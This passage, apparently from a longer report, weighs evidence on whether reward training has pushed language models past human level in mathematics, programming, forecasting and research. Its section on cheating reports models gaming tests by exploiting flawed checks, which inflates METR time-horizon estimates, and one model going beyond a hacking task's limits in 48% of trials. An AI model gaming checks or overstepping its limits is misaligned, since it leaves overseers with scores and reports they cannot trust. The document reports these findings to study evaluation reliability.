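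At least one model has since used more compute in post-training than in pretraining. Cursor, which makes programming tools, reports this in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). It increased reinforcement learning 20-fold from the previous version of its coding model and kept the same pretrained model. For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went to additional training and reinforcement learning, but does not give separate figures for the two. Both models specialise in programming, so the balance may be different for general-purpose models. Cursor still started from a model with broad pretraining, which for Composer 2.5 was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

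It is also unclear how much additional spending on reinforcement learning will help. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improves a model as much as letting it use 100 times as much compute to answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees that using more compute per answer is often cheaper for tasks a model can already solve that way. But it argues that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

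### Aiming pretraining at a skill

Developers can also keep next-token prediction but select or repeat relevant text, which gives a rare skill a larger share of each update without requiring a reward. Small models learned to compare countries this way, and Olmo 2 7B got much better at how-to instructions. Weighting text by learning time made loss fall only modestly faster.

The order of the text matters too, though less. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models with up to 3 billion parameters, and gave many of them easier text first. They measured difficulty in six ways, including how varied the vocabulary was and how well the text compressed. The best versions reached the accuracy of ordinary training in 18% to 45% fewer steps. Using the easy-to-hard order as a warm-up before returning to random order gave a lasting improvement of up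 to 3.5%.

When Zhang and colleagues sorted a fixed collection of text strictly from easy to hard, most of the early lead had disappeared by the end of training. Sorting by how hard the text was for a language model to predict helped at first, but performance dropped later. They suspect that text that is very hard to predict is often just noisy. A developer who chose the least predictable text in the hope of training expert skill might therefore collect many badly formatted pages.

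Continued pretraining takes a model already trained on broad text and trains it further on a narrower mixture, such as mathematics or code. Cursor did this with mostly code before starting reinforcement learning on Composer 2, the predecessor of Composer 2.5. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* gives two reasons for such a stage, which developers often call mid-training. The stage raises the model's success rate, so more attempts earn a reward, and it leaves the model less to learn from the reward. For instance, ordinary web text contains few examples of someone using software tools step by step, so a model trained only on such text would rarely complete a long programming task by chance.

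Two methods from 2025, Reinforcement Pre-Training and RLP, add a reward to next-token prediction. In both, the model writes out reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text. In Reinforcement Pre-Training, it gets a reward if its prediction is correct. In RLP, the reward is how much the reasoning raises the log-probability of the true token. If the reasoning raises the token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats.

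Any text can supply such rewards, so developers don't need a collection of problems with known answers. But the model has to write many tokens to learn from one, and it must already be able to write reasoning that sometimes helps. The reward also depends on what the writer wrote next, including any mistakes. These methods can teach a model to reason more usefully about text, but they don't reward it for outperforming the people who wrote the text.

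### The case for starting with reward

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, argue that developers should teach models to reason by reward before training them on human text. They think next-token prediction encourages models to rely on superficial patterns, and that reinforcement learning afterwards can't easily undo this. Their main analogy is with Go, where DeepMind's programs became stronger after the company stopped training them on human games.

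They tested this on a 9-by-9 board. One agent learned only from reward, while others imitated games by the top 100 players. The reward-only agent won every game against an agent that only imitated. Against agents that imitated first and then trained on reward with a penalty for moving away from human play, it won 66% of games when the penalty was mild and 92% when it was stricter.

The difference between 66% and 92% comes from the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that imitation itself did lasting harm. Han and colleagues accept that both approaches could reach the same strategy without a penalty and with unlimited training. AlphaGo Master began with human games and still became superhuman. Han and colleagues argue that language models generally need the penalty, because without it they learn to write gibberish that scores well. But Morris and colleagues used no penalty on GSM8K, where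 a program checked the answers, and accuracy still rose to 95%. They trained so few parameters, though, that their model may have stayed close to its starting point anyway.

Han and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to pick out vectors at right angles to a given one:

| Training | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 88% | 89% |
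| Imitating answers, then reward | 100% | 80% |
| Reward only | 94% | 93% |

Imitation did harm here, but the demonstrations gave only the answers, so the model learned to answer without reasoning. The model trained on reward alone had also had ordinary pretraining, and it got 89% of the new questions right before the experiment began. The result is a reason to avoid imitating answers that come without reasoning, but it is weak evidence on whether reward training could replace pretraining.

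Han and colleagues also tested models in two deliberately obscure programming languages. When asked to write programs that print a two-letter word in one of these languages, OpenAI's o1 succeeded 71% of the time after seeing one example, while five other models succeeded at most 3% of the time. Han and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helped o1, but o1 had already learned from human text.

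### Why Go could start from nothing

Han and colleagues concede that a language model can't yet learn from reward alone, because random attempts in natural language almost never succeed. In Go, random play succeeds half the time, because one side wins however badly both play. Each result provides about one bit of information, even as the network improves, because its opponent improves too.

A model learning to prove theorems has no weak opponent to beat early in training. There are about $10^{470}$ ways to write 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. Even if $10^{100}$ of them were valid proofs of a theorem, a random attempt would succeed about once in $10^{370}$ tries. No computer could make enough attempts to find one, so there would be nothing to reinforce. A proof in ordinary language is also hard for a program to check, so even a lucky success might go unrewarded. AlphaProof avoided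 the checking problem by using a formal language, but DeepMind still trained it on text and human proofs first.

Pretraining greatly raises these odds by improving coverage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model had a 15.6% success rate on AIME problems. At that rate, each result carries about 0.62 bits of information, more than half the one-bit maximum.

Han and colleagues hope to improve the odds another way, by starting with artificial puzzles that use very few tokens. With eight possible tokens, a random attempt matches a particular ten-token answer about once in a billion tries, compared with once in $10^{47}$ for a vocabulary of 50,000. The puzzles would gradually become more complex. The network would then keep its middle layers while learning to read and write ordinary language.

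The evidence that this would work is indirect. Han and colleagues point out that developers often train models on code before natural language, and that a transformer with random inner weights can learn some simple algorithms when only its input and output layers are trained. Neither shows that reasoning learned from puzzles would carry over to language. Han and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen puzzles might not transfer, and that generating new attempts throughout training takes far more compute than training on existing text.

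## Which skills have passed human level since 2023, and how were they trained?

In *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance*, Lee predicted superhuman reasoning, search and reading comprehension in 2023. He was wrong about the year, as the systems that now rival the best people at mathematics, programming and forecasting appeared in 2025 and 2026. It is harder to judge whether he was right about the method, because developers publish their scores but disclose little about training. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 flagship, OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much data or computing power it used for any of them.

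### GPT-4.5 against the first reasoning models

The nearest thing to a comparison of the two routes at the frontier dates from early 2025 and is now history. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 that February, having improved it mainly by scaling up pretraining. A few weeks earlier it had released o3-mini, a small model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.5 compared both with GPT-4o, an older model, and gave these percentages:

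| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| MMMLU (knowledge questions in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row, including mathematics, so the larger model gained something even on the skills that reward training improves most. But o3-mini was far ahead of both on the competition problems and the software repairs. GPT-4.5 did better on factual knowledge, correctly answering 62.5% of the short questions in SimpleQA, against 15% for o3-mini and 47% for o1, a larger reasoning model. This fits the research on rare facts, since a reward for correct reasoning can't supply a fact that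 the model never learned.

SWE-Lancer is the exception. GPT-4.5 scored three times as high as o3-mini on it, even though tests check much of the work, as they do on SWE-bench. A model trained on checkable rewards evidently doesn't always do better on checkable tasks.

In an earlier OpenAI test, experts answering GPQA questions in their own fields scored about 70%. GPT-4.5 was therefore roughly level with them, although OpenAI had given it instruction tuning and RLHF as well as pretraining. The models' different sizes also complicate the comparison with o3-mini. GPT-4.5 mostly answered directly while o3-mini wrote out long reasoning, so the gap in mathematics reflects both the difference in training and the longer reasoning.

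### Mathematics

A year after AlphaProof's silver-medal score, an experimental OpenAI language model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language rather than Lean. According to The Decoder, three former IMO winners graded the proofs. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning system trained with reinforcement learning, but did not disclose its architecture, training data or cost. The result compares the model only with school students, though very good ones.

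FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with known answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the current version. GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved 13% of an earlier version in one run. These scores can't be compared with a human score, because although each problem's author knew the answer, nobody has reported how a specialist would do on the whole set.

OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. This access probably isn't the main reason for the high scores. Five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved over two runs were among the 20 that Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, scored 87.8% on the current version.

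Unsolved problems allow a clearer comparison with humans. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he considered significant and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each attempted every problem once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, disproving one conjecture with a counterexample in 15 hours for $218 and proving another in 16 hours for $247. The other four models solved none.

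Epoch AI also ran more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved one of the five in all six attempts and two others in only one of three attempts each, while 172 attempts at the unsolved problems all failed. As with pass@k, the number of problems solved depends on the number of attempts.

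Only complete proofs in Lean counted as solutions, which may hide some mathematical ability. An OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture earlier in 2026 with an 18-page argument, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the argument used. The requirement also makes the successes unusually trustworthy, because a separate checker with its own copy of the statement accepts a proof only if it proves exactly that statement from permitted axioms.

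Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that someone had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release on 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough.

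Some of these results are much better supported than others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

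A problem may also be open because few people have tried it. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of which had formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can work out the model's strengths and weaknesses.

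OpenAI's most famous claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September it announced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time, produced by a model it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The published version was narrower than the announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different but valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes this dispute and OpenAI's 26 October claim about the Yang–Mills problem in physics. OpenAI has kept that 1,147-page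 proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

Two mathematicians who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas in its proof, which OpenAI denies. Similar but milder concerns arose about an earlier set of ten results from August. OpenAI had said that those problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without proper citation. If the hardest step of a new proof came from a person, the proof is a weaker example of a model going beyond people than it first appears, although human mathematicians also build on one another's work.

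Even with these doubts, Astra has reached the highest of the three standards for "superhuman" on particular problems. The two Erdős solutions from the fixed-budget run are the best evidence, because an outside organisation set the terms and a program checked the proofs. But two out of 68 isn't general superiority over mathematicians. (No mathematician would be likely to solve even two of them in 72 hours each, but mathematicians normally choose their problems and spend years on them.)

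### Programming

At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the main contest for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, while the best human team solved 11. The system solved 11 problems on its first submission and the hardest one on its ninth. Beating the best student teams is close to beating the best specialists, though many of the strongest contest programmers have already graduated. OpenAI used several general-purpose reasoning models, including GPT-5, and said it had not trained any of them specifically for this contest. It did not disclose how much it had trained them on other competitive programming.

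Other contests have been closer. AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs contests in which programmers look for the best approximate answer to problems that have no perfect solution. At the 2025 world final, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak came first and an OpenAI model came second. That December, an agent from Sakana AI beat about 800 entrants to win a regular AtCoder contest, which has a weaker field than a final. The agent used existing commercial models and tried many candidate programs, so its win came partly from search.

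There is much less evidence on ordinary software work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode, but gives no human score for either. Without one, 53% could be far above or far below what professional programmers would score. Contests are the exception, because people take the same test at the same time.

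### Forecasting

Metaculus runs tournaments in which people estimate the probability of future events. In February 2026, its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models, and Metaculus (2026) projected that models might pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions were about things that had not happened yet, such as the price of oil over the summer, so no system could have found the answers in its training data.

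Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, such bots use general-purpose language models rather than models trained specifically for the kind of question they answer. Some start-ups combine models from several companies and have them debate. They also rerun their bots on past questions, using only information from before the event, and keep the instructions that lead to better forecasts. This is a kind of direct optimisation, but it changes the instructions and data given to a model rather than its weights. There is no public information on how much, if at all, the underlying models were trained to forecast.

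The people in the cup were not necessarily the world's best, so the win doesn't show that Metaculus's projection came true early. A comparison with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record, would be stronger evidence. A 2015 study found that, 300 days ahead, superforecasters could tell which events would happen about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claimed that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters.

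Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison all come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the weakness it identifies is real. The models keep improving and receiving new questions, while the people no longer take part, so the comparison has to rely on a statistical adjustment.

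Another difficulty is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on some questions, so two forecasters could seem equally good on them because both stay near that price. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the benchmark's forecasters did worse than the price they received, and that none reliably beat it. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, describes the recent tournaments as more like exhibitions than strict contests. The forecaster thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's but that its speed makes up for this. In half an hour a model can do research that would take him a week, and one bot read election results in Amharic to answer a single question. AI's advantage in persuasion over expert debaters also came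 largely from speed.

Human forecasters still seem to be better than AI at some kinds of question. Experts who spoke to Scott Alexander for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI remained worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. These are harder to score because the condition often doesn't come true.

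### Open-ended research

Besides solving stated problems, a researcher has to decide what to measure, notice when a result is misleading and judge whether an answer is worth publishing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested this with research questions from two AI papers that had not yet been published. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

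The agents completed the part of the work that a program can easily check, but failed on the part that depends on expert judgement. However, the test covered only two papers, the models predate Astra, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed whether, or how, they rewarded these models for research judgement, so we can't tell whether such training was missing or hasn't worked yet.

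Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's newest model is already generating its own problems as well as solving stated ones. Several told Scientific American that certain questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

### Cheating, tools and thinking time

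A model can also score highly by cheating on the test. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. This roughly 24-fold difference is larger than the difference between many successive generations of models.

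Cheating is a particular problem for testing Lee's argument, because direct optimisation may raise a score by improving the skill, the ability to cheat, or both. Models can learn to exploit flaws in a program's check just as they exploit errors in a reward model. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond the task's limits. Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and OpenAI reports 0% for Astra on the same test.

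Some results are less exposed to this than others. Models can't cheat when forecasting next month's oil price, and Epoch AI ran its Erdős attempts without network access, using a proof checker designed to withstand deliberate cheating. Benchmarks that developers run themselves, on material that has been public for years, deserve more suspicion. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it but only 39% on a new version that OpenAI built from flaws found in the previous three months, and Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, but OpenAI built the new version because models might have already seen the old ones.

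The software around a model, often called a harness, can also greatly affect its score. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its earlier reasoning between requests. Its training was the same in both cases. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested, which is a lower bar than beating the best person.

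Thinking time is the hardest confound to remove. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model worked for about 88 hours before the proof was formalised in Lean, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Reinforcement learning taught models to use long reasoning well, so some of the benefit of extra thinking time belongs to training. But between 2023 and 2026, developers increased pretraining, reward training, tools and thinking time together. Nobody has published an experiment at this scale that separates their effects by giving the same base model each one without the others.

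### Whether checkable skills improved faster

If Lee is right about direct optimisation, skills that can be scored easily and reliably should have improved most. TechSpot describes a growing effort to train models on such skills, including mathematics and programming. The results in those two fields fit this prediction, and so does the failure of the research agents. Humour also fits so far, because nobody has published a test in which a model's captions beat the best human ones.

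Persuasion is the clearest exception, because no program can score it and the researchers gave the models that beat elite debaters only instructions, not special training. Forecasting is also an exception, even though events eventually provide an exact score, because the cup's winner used general models and the known optimisation took place outside them. The olympiad proofs of 2025 are a partial exception. They were written in ordinary language, so scoring such proofs in training must have required more than comparing answers.

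A reliable check also does not guarantee quick success. A program can verify any Lean proof, yet four of the five models in Epoch AI's run solved no Erdős problems.

The pattern may also look stronger than it is, because checkable skills are the easiest to measure. Nobody has a benchmark for running a charity or raising a difficult child, so the published results would look much the same whether models had improved at these as quickly as at mathematics or hardly at all.

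### Lee's three skills

**Reasoning.** By 2026, three years after Lee's date, models had used reasoning to find proofs that no specialist had found. These proofs cover some problems in mathematics, and the research agents' failures show that the models' success doesn't extend to everything people call reasoning.

**Search.** Lee didn't define "search", but if he meant finding information, the best test is probably BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Astra scored 91.5%. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark in 2025, human trainers who had up to two hours per question solved about 29%. The trainers were not professional researchers, so the result shows an advantage over capable people rather than specialists.

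**Reading comprehension.** Models had passed the human scores on some standard tests before Lee wrote, but those scores came from ordinary paid workers. Astra can now find the right one of eight similar passages in a text of up to a million tokens 96% of the time, and far faster than any person could, but this task measures retrieval more than understanding. Nobody seems to have compared models with expert readers, such as historians or judges, on what a difficult text means.

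Lee's prediction was more accurate about the method than the date. As he expected, developers started from pretrained models that were already fairly capable, and scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly once they trained these models with rewards. But he also expected them to optimise for one skill at a time. OpenAI describes its olympiad and programming systems as general-purpose, and the forecasting and persuasion results came from general models given suitable instructions or tools. Either training on checkable tasks improves skills that nobody rewarded, or developers rewarded more skills than they have disclosed.
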